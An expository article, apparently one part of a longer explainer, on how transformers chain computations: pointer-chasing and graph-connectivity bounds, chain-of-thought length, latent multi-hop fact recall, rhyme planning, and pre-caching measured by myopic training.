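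Peng and colleagues proved a related bound that depends on the size of the table. For a long enough chain, one layer needs at least on the order of √(*n*/*Hdp*) written steps. A table with four times as many entries can therefore require twice as many steps.

Both proofs use versions of a classical problem in which two people, Alice and Bob, each hold a table of pointers into the other's table. If they take turns sending the next entry, *k* hops take *k* short messages. For a million entries and ten hops, they need ten messages of 20 bits. With one message fewer, they need to send far more bits in total. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) gives the best known lower bound for methods that never make an error, which is on the order of a million bits for these numbers. Alice and Bob would have to send a large part of a table because they can't tell in advance which entries they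 will need.

Deeper transformers might need fewer written steps, because they can make several hops before writing each token. Sanford and colleagues leave open how far layers and written steps can replace each other.

### Connections in a graph

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and links between them, called edges. Each vertex can be linked to many others, so there may be many routes to follow from it. Two vertices are connected if any route leads from one to the other.

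Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can also use doubling to find all the connected parts of a graph. The number of layers grows with log *D*, where *D* is the largest distance between two connected vertices, and the width has to grow as a small power of the input length. If the conjecture about rings is true, no transformer of modest width can use much less depth on graphs with long distances. Graph neural networks need far more depth at the same width because they pass messages only along edges, whereas a transformer lets a vertex exchange information directly with one many edges away.

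Small trained transformers can triple the distance they handle with each added layer, rather than just double it. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that networks with *L* layers could handle distances of up to 3ᴸ, or 9 edges with two layers and 27 with three. Their accuracy was over 99% for connected pairs closer than this, but their predictions were unreliable for pairs further apart. The experiments used a simplified type of transformer on random graphs with 24 or 64 vertices, and a standard two-layer transformer had the same limit.

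Tripling is possible if each vertex stores a list of all the vertices within distance *r*. Two vertices up to 2*r* apart have lists that overlap, so one can attend to the other and copy its list, which reaches another *r* edges. The vectors must be large enough to hold the lists.

Connectivity is harder in directed graphs, whose edges can be followed in only one direction. Peng and colleagues point out that a fixed-depth transformer can solve this version at every input length only if the problem is in L, and most researchers believe it isn't.

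### One long chain of thought or many short ones

A model can use extra computation to write one long chain of thought, or to write many short ones and combine their answers, for example by majority vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on graph connectivity. Each graph has two separate parts, and the model has to decide which of two target vertices is connected to a starting vertex, so guessing is right half the time.

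The first proof covers extremely short chains of thought and assumes that TC0 doesn't contain L. Under that assumption, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length is hardly better than guessing on large graphs, because neither writing a fixed number of tokens nor counting the votes takes the computation outside TC0. A single chain can solve the problem if its length grows polynomially with the size of the graph.

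For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simplified model in which each written step reveals the neighbours of one vertex. They designed "bridge" graphs, which have several stages in a row. In each stage, a short path and a path twice as long lead to the same junction. With *d* stages and short paths of *l* edges, the shortest route has *ld* edges. A search that can examine slightly more than 2*ld* vertices almost always succeeds if *d* is large. If each chain is about a quarter shorter, with a budget slightly below 1.5*ld*, any search is barely better than a coin toss, and a majority vote needs a number of chains that grows exponentially with *d*.

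They then trained four-layer transformers on bridge graphs that also had dead ends. Some learned to write only the shortest route, some to write a route that might include the longer paths, and some to write a full search, including wrong turns. The table gives results for five stages. A chain counts as valid if it is a connected exploration from the start to a target.

| Training examples | Valid chains | Chance of writing such a route by random choices |
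|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 0.0% | 0.13% |
| Any direct route | 11.16% | 4.2% |
| Full search | 100% | – |

The networks that wrote short chains apparently couldn't look far enough ahead to choose the right path. There are three ways to go at the start and four at each later junction, including a way back along the path not taken. Choosing at random therefore finds the shortest route with probability 1/(3 × 4⁴), or 1 in 768, and a 90% chance of finding it at least once would require nearly 1,800 attempts. In tests with three stages, the benefit of repeated attempts closely followed this kind of calculation.

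Mirtaheri and colleagues found a similar pattern in three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. The models did no better than guessing without a chain of thought but could be very accurate with a long one. Their accuracy rose noticeably only after about a thousand tokens, partly because the chains began with a description of the general approach. Majority voting became useful only after the individual chains were long enough to beat guessing.

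The theoretical advantage of longer chains depends on the assumption that each step reveals only one vertex's neighbours, which nobody has proved for transformers. A network with enough layers can look several edges ahead, as the tripling results show. Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that, as chains got longer, extra attempts eventually became a better use of computation than extra length.

Training can also teach a model to write longer chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a network trained on direct routes through three-stage graphs and repeatedly trained it on its own valid chains. Four rounds raised the share of valid chains from 21% to 92%. The chains also grew longer because the network learned to backtrack from wrong turns, which none of its original training examples showed.

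## Answering questions that chain several facts

In the pointer problems, the prompt contained the whole table. A question such as "what is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" comes with no table, so a model has to find two facts in its weights, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The question never mentions Texas, which is the result of the first lookup and the key to the second. Researchers call it the bridge entity.

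Without a chain of thought, a model answering a question that chains two facts has to look up both in a single forward pass. Models often fail at this even when they can correctly answer a separate question about each fact. Press and colleagues measured this failure in 2023 and called it the compositionality gap.

### How a model recalls one fact

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Texas is". Geva and colleagues (2023) proposed that a transformer recalls the answer in two stages. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information about Texas at the last token of its name, such as that it is a state, that it borders Mexico and that its capital is Austin. In later layers, attention at the final position copies the piece of information needed to complete the prompt. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this account to longer chains of facts.

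A feed-forward block can store facts in its two matrices. Each row of the first matrix acts as a pattern. If the vector at a position matches the pattern, the block adds the corresponding column of the second matrix to that vector. For example, if a row matches Texas, its corresponding column can add a representation of Austin. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, cite evidence that such facts are stored mainly in the lower and middle layers, while upper layers matter more for multi-step computation. They warn against treating this as a strict division.

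Of the tokens in a name, only the last has access to the whole name, as with the phrases in a grammar. If the name comes before the request, as in "Texas has its capital in", that token cannot attend to the request, so most of the facts that the early layers gather at it go unused, as do most of the jumps in pointer doubling.

### Why the layers have to be in the right order

To answer the Dallas question, a model has to identify Texas before it reaches the layers that store the state's capital. The table shows two imaginary 32-layer models that store the same two facts in different layers.

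| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that store "Dallas is in Texas" | 6–8 | 18–20 |
| Layers that store "the capital of Texas is Austin" | 14–16 | 10–12 |
| Which state is Dallas in? | Texas | Texas |
| What is the capital of Texas? | Austin | Austin |
| What is the capital of the state containing Dallas? | Austin | no answer from these lookups |

Model B can answer the simple question about Texas because the name enters at the bottom of the grid and is available by layer 10. In the Dallas question, the model doesn't identify Texas until about layer 20, after layers 10 to 12 have run.

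Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) calculated in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, two facts would be in the right order half the time. If order were the only obstacle, models should therefore get about 50% of two-hop questions right, or more if they store some facts in several places. By the same reasoning, three facts stored once each would be in order one time in six, and four facts one time in 24.

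### Finding the two lookups inside a model

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) wrote 82,020 two-hop queries from facts in Wikidata, a public database, to find out where the lookups happen. One query is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They tested six open models with 32 to 80 layers.

The researchers first removed queries that a model could complete even with part of the wording left out, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared queries that the model got right with those it got wrong despite completing both single facts correctly.

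Their main tool, Patchscopes, uses the model to describe its own activations. They wrote a second prompt that listed names with a short description of each and ended in a placeholder. They then replaced the placeholder's activation with one copied from the original query and let the model continue the text. If it described John Lennon, they concluded that the copied activation represented him.

The table gives the average layer at which the bridge first becomes readable at the last token of the subject (Imagine), and the average layer at which the answer first becomes readable at the last token of the query.

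| Model | Number of layers | Bridge, queries answered correctly | Bridge, queries answered wrongly | Answer, queries answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

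In every model, the bridge appeared about four to nine layers before the answer, as a two-step process would require. Biran and colleagues also report that the bridge generally formed later when the model failed. That is true of four of the six models, but the difference is small in most of them.

Patchscopes found the bridge at the subject in only 46% to 75% of the correctly answered queries. It may have missed the bridge in some of the remaining queries, and the models may have answered others in a different way.

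Information about the bridge then has to reach the end of the query. To test this, Biran and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the output changed. They also used two other tests to look for the bridge at the last position. At least one of the three tests detected a transfer in 71% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. The detected transfers were mostly in the middle layers.

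### Giving a late result to earlier layers

If some failures happen because the bridge forms too late, moving it to an earlier layer should fix them. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They recorded an activation at a later layer, ran the same query again, and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. This gave the model more layers after the bridge had formed, without any new training.

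Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. But Biran and colleagues tried many pairs of layers for each query and counted a success if any pair produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some successes may be luck. The method is also impractical for answering questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

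At the last position, back-patching worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as we would expect if the model had run out of layers. At the subject, it worked best when the activation came from fairly low layers. Repeating these layers may have helped the model find the bridge. The experiment therefore supports the idea that models run out of layers, but we can't tell from it how many failures have that cause.

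### Replacing Texas with California

Reading Texas from an activation doesn't prove that the model uses it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using the Dallas question and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with 30 million features, each active on few inputs and often with a recognisable meaning. They then traced which features activated which others.

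Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated another group of features that made the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas features and this group led the model to answer "Austin".

Since the replacement only approximates the real model, Lindsey and colleagues checked these links by changing the features in Claude itself:

| Change | Result |
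|---|---|
| Suppress Dallas | Texas weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the group that favours capitals | the model gives something other than a capital |
| Suppress Texas and activate California | the model answers Sacramento |

The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same question about Oakland, and Claude's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If Claude had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the replacement would have made no difference, so the change is good evidence that the answer depends on the intermediate step of identifying the state. Features for some places outside the United States also worked as replacements but needed stronger activation.

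However, the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. The Dallas example shows that a large model can chain two facts this way, but not how often it does.

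### Removing shortcuts

A model's training data may include many texts that mention Dallas and Austin together. The model could then answer correctly without using any facts about Texas, so accuracy on familiar facts is hard to interpret.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested each hop separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge between the two facts. They first tested whether an indirect description of Wonder increased the model's internal recall of him compared with a description of someone else. They then tested whether stronger recall helped the model use what it had stored about his mother. They found substantial evidence for the first hop and moderate evidence for the second, but the evidence varied a lot with the type of prompt. Larger models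 did better on the first hop but not on the second.

Another way is to remove questions that allow a shortcut. Biran and colleagues removed queries that a model could guess from part of the wording, but this doesn't exclude questions whose facts appeared together in the model's training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter question set, SOCRATES, which leaves out questions whose starting entity and answer appear together in training text.

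In tests of 41 models on this set, the best models could combine about 80% of the facts they had when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% or 6% when it was a year. One question with a year as the bridge asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A single figure for two-hop ability therefore means little unless we know what kinds of facts the test contains.

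### Combining newly learned facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training text by inventing their facts. They made 693 chains of three names. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts, which means they trained the existing models further on new text.

For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained a combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, so the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings, and Balesni and colleagues kept the combined questions for the test.

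All four models learned the separate facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps, but they performed at chance when they couldn't. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability the model assigned to any given answer. The correct answers were about as probable as answers shuffled at random between questions, so training hadn't given these two models even a weak tendency towards the right answer.

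Balesni and colleagues tested whether Llama failed because its layers held the facts in the wrong order. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the facts about marriages, and only layers 12 to 24 on the facts about birthplaces. This put the facts in the right order, but the model still failed. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

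The result changed when they changed where the facts came from.

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt with ten unrelated chains | above chance |
| One invented, one from the original training | about 20% |

When both facts appear in the same training document, the model may answer correctly without two lookups, because it can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing. If the facts are in the prompt, attention can read them there, as in the pointer problems, so the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights.

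The result in the last row is much harder to explain away. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on facts that linked fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked for a property of the real thing, such as who created it. They used 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question. The models were over 99% accurate on the new facts and about 65% on the existing ones. They correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both, roughly a third of what we might expect if they could combine every pair of facts they knew.

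No training text could have linked the fictional woman to Scala's creator, so the model had to combine the facts itself. Balesni and colleagues consider this definitive evidence that language models can do two-hop reasoning in a single pass.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failures come from a mismatch between two representations of the bridge. When a model trains on "Russ is married to Hay", it learns a representation that makes it output "Hay". Looking up Hay's birthplace may need the different representation that forms when the model reads "Hay". A chain of thought removes the mismatch because the model writes the name and then reads it as a token. The mismatch doesn't explain why the lookup works for Scala, and the researchers leave that question open.

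### Practice at combining facts

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (June 2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so they controlled all the training data. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, and gave each person one friend and one enemy.

They divided these people into an exposed group and a held-out group. The training text contained the separate facts about everyone, but it could include combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, only for the exposed group. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so a held-out person never served as the bridge in a combined fact either.

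They then trained the models to answer combined questions about some of the exposed people and tested them on the rest. The table gives two-hop accuracy for the smallest model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

| Combined facts in the original training text | Other exposed people | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that don't name the friend | 54% | 1% |
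| Both kinds, as sentences and as database-style records | 76% | 1% |

Across all nine ways of adding combined facts, accuracy for held-out people never rose above 2%. In one run with a Llama-style model, accuracy for held-out people was 99% on single facts and 1% on combined ones, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the low accuracy. Without combined facts in the training text, larger models of up to 774 million parameters did no better on held-out people.

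Sentences that name the friend didn't help on their own, probably because the model could read the friend's name instead of having to find it. Sentences that omit the name are closer to the test, but they may let the model store the friend's birthday as one more fact about the person and retrieve it in a single lookup. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general method for combining facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% to 2%, even for exposed people.

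They argue that a model must see an entity in combined facts during its original training before it can combine facts about that entity. Balesni's example of a fictional Scala fan is consistent with this, because the bridge was Scala, which had appeared in text before fine-tuning, even though the fan had not. In both experiments where models failed completely, the bridge was an invented person who had never been a bridge in training.

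The two results are compatible if the model needs practice at the second lookup. When a model trains on "Where was Hay born?", the name is in the text and the fact can be stored in any layer. That training doesn't prepare the model to find the birthplace from a representation of Hay that forms halfway through the layers. Text about real programming languages or countries may give it that practice. Karmim and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Ye and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained on symbols could do a second hop only if they had seen similar questions.

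This is still an inference from small or artificial experiments. Karmim and colleagues used only two relations and one ratio of single to combined facts. Long natural documents often mention related facts together, but it is unclear whether this trains large models well enough without anyone adding combined facts on purpose.

### Longer chains in less orderly layers

Most of the evidence that facts appear in order comes from two-hop questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes on chains of up to four hops from the MQuAKE dataset. They looked at cases where GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B correctly answered both the full question and a question about each fact in the chain. The table shows the earliest layer, on average, at which they could read the first bridge and the final answer in Llama.

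| Hops | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two hops, the order matches the results of Biran and colleagues. With four hops, the answer appears before the first bridge. If the model worked through the chain one fact at a time, the answer should have appeared last.

Liu and colleagues propose a looser form of recall, in which shallow layers bring up many related entities at once, at several positions, and deeper attention layers select from them. In the Dallas question, the words "capital" and "state" might bring up Austin along with other state capitals before the model has worked out that Dallas is in Texas. When Liu and colleagues corrupted activations in shallow layers, the probability of the right answer fell, which suggests that this early recall contributes to the answer. The effect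 was stronger in the weaker model and for longer chains.

Loose recall would also explain why, in a 2024 study, models could still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the first fact.

The four-hop result warrants caution. Patchscopes can give noisy readings in shallow layers, although Llama's reversal remained after Liu and colleagues filtered these out. GPT-J didn't show the same reversal. Across its 42 four-hop questions, a small sample, the first bridge appeared at layer 5.4 on average and the answer at layer 9.5. An answer that is readable early may also be only one of many candidates.

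A lookup still needs its key from a lower layer, but the finding weakens the assumption that a model must do four lookups in sequence to answer a four-hop question. A partial match with several clues may be enough, especially if there are few plausible answers.

### How many hops recent models can manage

Balesni and colleagues found that the most capable models they tested were clearly more accurate with written steps than without, though the gap seemed to narrow as models grew. An informal test from September 2026 suggests that the newest models can handle longer chains. One researcher wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, gave them to two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and told the models to answer immediately. Each model gave 540 answers, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of them.

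Four of the questions form a series asking for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. An airport is named after the inventor, and each question describes the airport's city less directly than the one before.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital city along the Danube | 70% | 0% |
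| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as we would expect if each description adds a lookup. The researcher put Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

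These limits are rough impressions. One person chose the questions, several of them overlap, and repeating a question 20 or 50 times doesn't show much about how a model would do on others. The questions were new, so neither model is likely to have memorised the answers, but a model could still skip a step or guess from several clues, as Liu and colleagues describe. The series also mixes recalling facts with counting letters.

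The researcher hypothesizes that looping gives Astra an advantage, since it reportedly runs some of its layers more than once in a pass. In the earlier example, Model B's representation of Texas forms at about layer 20. If layers 10 to 12 ran again after that, they could use it to find Austin. This is much like back-patching, but built into the model's design. A loop can also return a whole vector to the lower layers, which carries far more information than a written token. But Astra and Sol may differ in size, training data and much else, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the improvement comes from looping.

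## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model answering the Dallas question needs its intermediate result, Texas, to predict the next word. Other intermediate results may not be useful until much later in the text. A poet whose first line ends in "grab it" can improvise the second line and look for a rhyme when they reach the last word, or choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. Language models learn by predicting one token at a time, so we might expect them to improvise.

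### Rabbit at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues, too, expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise when they gave it the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then traced the features that had led to "rabbit", using the same method as for the Dallas question.

At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of "rabbit" six words later.

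To check this in Claude itself, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem. They made this change at one position at a time, and only the change at the line break affected the final word.

The rabbit features also influenced the words in between. They activated features that normally precede comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison and leads naturally to the other rhyme.

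They then added the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude originally wrote a line ending in "night", but with the "green" feature added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One line they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

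The 70% figure measures how much control these features can have when someone sets them by hand, not how often Claude uses them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed the features in the other half, or Claude doesn't always choose a rhyme in advance.

### Where other models keep the rhyme

Claude's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of many first lines with one rhyme, such as "light", and subtracted the average for another, such as "wing". Then, using a technique called steering, they added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single position in a new poem.

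In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as a correct rhyme did without steering.

A model that improvised might also produce this result. The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so changing that word's activations from "wing" to "light" may have the same effect as changing the word itself. Better evidence of planning would be rhyme information that the model has moved elsewhere, or words in the second line that prepare for the rhyme.

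In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for rhyme information at the line break in 14 models from three families. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations there. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. In the Gemma 3 family, the advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

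They then used activation patching with pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one position, in all layers, from the "fear" line into the "fright" line. The table shows how often the model's second line then rhymed with the last word of the line they copied from, in 100 attempts per model and position.

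| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. In the other models, later positions apparently get the rhyme directly from the last word before the break. The line break in those models may contain rhyme information only because it attends to that word. A probe alone can't show whether a model uses the information.

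In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Changing the activations at the last word changes the rhyme before that layer, and changing those at the line break does so after it. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Copying only what these heads brought from the last word changed the rhyme in 57% of attempts, compared with 63% for copying the whole activation at the best single layer. These percentages are rough because they used only five pairs of lines.

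Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Size alone can't explain this, since Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B. Neither group knows what explains the difference.

### Words that lead up to the rhyme

A model that plans must also choose earlier words that suit the ending, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls backward planning. In forward planning, the model's representation of a later word causes it to write that word. For example, if a model represents Austin when it reads "The capital of Texas", this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. This need not involve backward planning, because the model could predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital.

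Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by deleting the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second line, then asking the model to complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model again chose a word with the original rhyme, such as "trick", the remaining words must have favoured that rhyme. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. When steering had changed the rhyme, they returned to the new rhyme about as often as they had returned to the original one without steering.

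Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They traced features in couplets that the models had completed correctly. Around halfway through the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieved the rhyming sound. The sound stays available until the model uses it, which is closer to improvising.

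Hanna and Ameisen also replaced the features for one rhyming sound with those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60% for the 14B model. The replacement also changed some of the words before the rhyme, but those words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and kept the new features in place, the models produced the new rhyme equally often from the changed line and the original one.

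A difference between the two tests may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the new rhyme features in place, so the model could still choose the rhyme at the last moment, even if the second line prepared for it poorly. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so their test can detect even slight preparation. But a model could pass it by preparing only a word or two ahead, for example by writing "in the" before "night". Hanna and Ameisen found features for such short phrases in a small minority of couplets.

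Looking one word ahead seems to be more common. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". In Qwen3 14B, Hanna and Ameisen found that features for "accountant" were already active at "is" and activated features for choosing between "a" and "an". Suppressing the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely in such sentences. The two smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models sometimes failed, but did much better when the researchers multiplied the noun features by five.

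Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 models when they asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering towards "heart" at the question mark made the models use "a" more often and "an" less often, before they had written the noun.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

At the line break, Claude is predicting the first word of the next line. The rabbit features might help with that, since a line about a rabbit may begin differently from one about a habit. Claude could therefore be computing them to predict that first word, with any help they give in predicting later words being accidental.

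Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call features of this kind breadcrumbs. The alternative is pre-caching, where the model computes something at one position that doesn't help its prediction there but helps a later one. Intervening on a feature can show that later positions use it, but not why the model learned to compute it. Wu and colleagues therefore changed how they trained their models.

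Ordinary training can produce pre-caching even though each position predicts only one token. Suppose position 9 attends to position 3. If the prediction at position 9 is wrong, training adjusts both the weights used at position 9 and those used at position 3, so that the activations at position 3 become more useful to position 9. The total change is a sum with one term for each pair of positions *i* ≤ *j*, and each term describes how the weights used at position *i* affect the error at position *j*.

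Myopic training keeps only the terms where *i* = *j*, which for a text of 64 tokens is 64 terms out of 2,080. The model can still attend to earlier positions and learn what to fetch from them, so it can use breadcrumbs. But training never adjusts the computation at one position to reduce the loss at a later one, so it doesn't encourage pre-caching. The difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training, which Wu and colleagues call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

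"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" proves that myopic training reaches a solution without pre-caching under certain conditions, including that the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). A real transformer's loss is not strongly convex, so the gaps the paper measures are only estimates.

The first experiment used a task that nearly forces a small transformer to pre-cache. Each position receives a random number *x* and a switch. The position has to output *x* if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous positions if it is on. A position's output therefore never depends on the sine of its own number.

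A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing one sine at every position in the first layer and adding up ten of them in the second. Without pre-caching, the second layer has to fetch ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines itself. The table shows the loss divided by the probability that the switch is on. A network that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Probability that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
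|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The myopically trained network did little better than always outputting zero. With ordinary training, the network pre-cached even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. At that rate, there is about a 90% chance that no later position will need a given sine.

Linear probes gave more direct evidence. After the ordinary network's first layer, they could recover the sine of the number at a given position, but not the sines of earlier numbers. Those could be recovered after the second layer, as expected if the network uses the two-step method. The probes can't have computed the sines themselves, because sin(10*x*) has almost no linear relationship with *x*.

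### How much pre-caching language needs

Wu and colleagues got a different result with ordinary text. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million 64-token passages. They compared ordinary and myopic training with a version in which no position could use information from earlier ones.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

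Earlier text lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training. Breadcrumbs can therefore provide about 94% of the benefit. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation for the next token, but it did worse than the ordinary model as the text got longer.

A second comparison suggests that helping later positions only slightly worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions. Wu and colleagues trained another network to predict each token using the ordinary model's activations for all the earlier positions. This network did not have to compute anything for later positions, but its loss was only 0.02 lower.

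Pre-caching matters more in larger models. In the Pythia family, the myopia gap widened with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. But these models had ordinary training before the experiment began. Part of the gap may therefore come from disrupting pre-caching they had already learned, and models trained myopically from the start might show a smaller gap.

These results fit the small amount of planning that Hanna and Ameisen found in couplets. End rhymes are a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model can predict text well without preparing for them. Average loss could also hide pre-caching that matters for a few tokens. The experiments used passages of only 64 tokens, so they can't measure preparation over longer distances.

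### A path that has to be found from its end

In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan designed a task in which one step requires looking ahead. The task uses a path-star graph, which has several separate arms leading out from one starting point. The model receives the links in random order, together with the start and the end of one arm, and must write out the path between them.

Suppose the start is 5 and the three arms are:

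- 5 → 8 → 2 → 6
- 5 → 1 → 9 → 4
- 5 → 7 → 3 → 0

If the goal is 4, the answer is 5, 1, 9, 4. The links from 5 lead to 8, 1 and 7, and nothing about these three numbers shows which one is right. The model has to work backwards from the goal, finding that 9 leads to 4 and that 1 leads to 9. After it writes 1, it has no more choices to make.

During ordinary training, the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. The table shows how this affects the example.

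| Token to predict | Part of the answer already given | What the model has to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | the arm that ends in 4, by working backwards |
| 9 | 5, 1 | the link from 1 |
| 4 | 5, 1, 9 | the link from 9 |

The model soon learns to follow the link from the last number it was given, which is enough to predict every token except the first choice. Training still adjusts earlier positions to help later ones, but this no longer improves the later predictions, because the correct arm is already in the text before them. The only remaining signal comes from the first choice. To get that right reliably, the model would have to learn the whole backward search at once, with no feedback on the intermediate steps.

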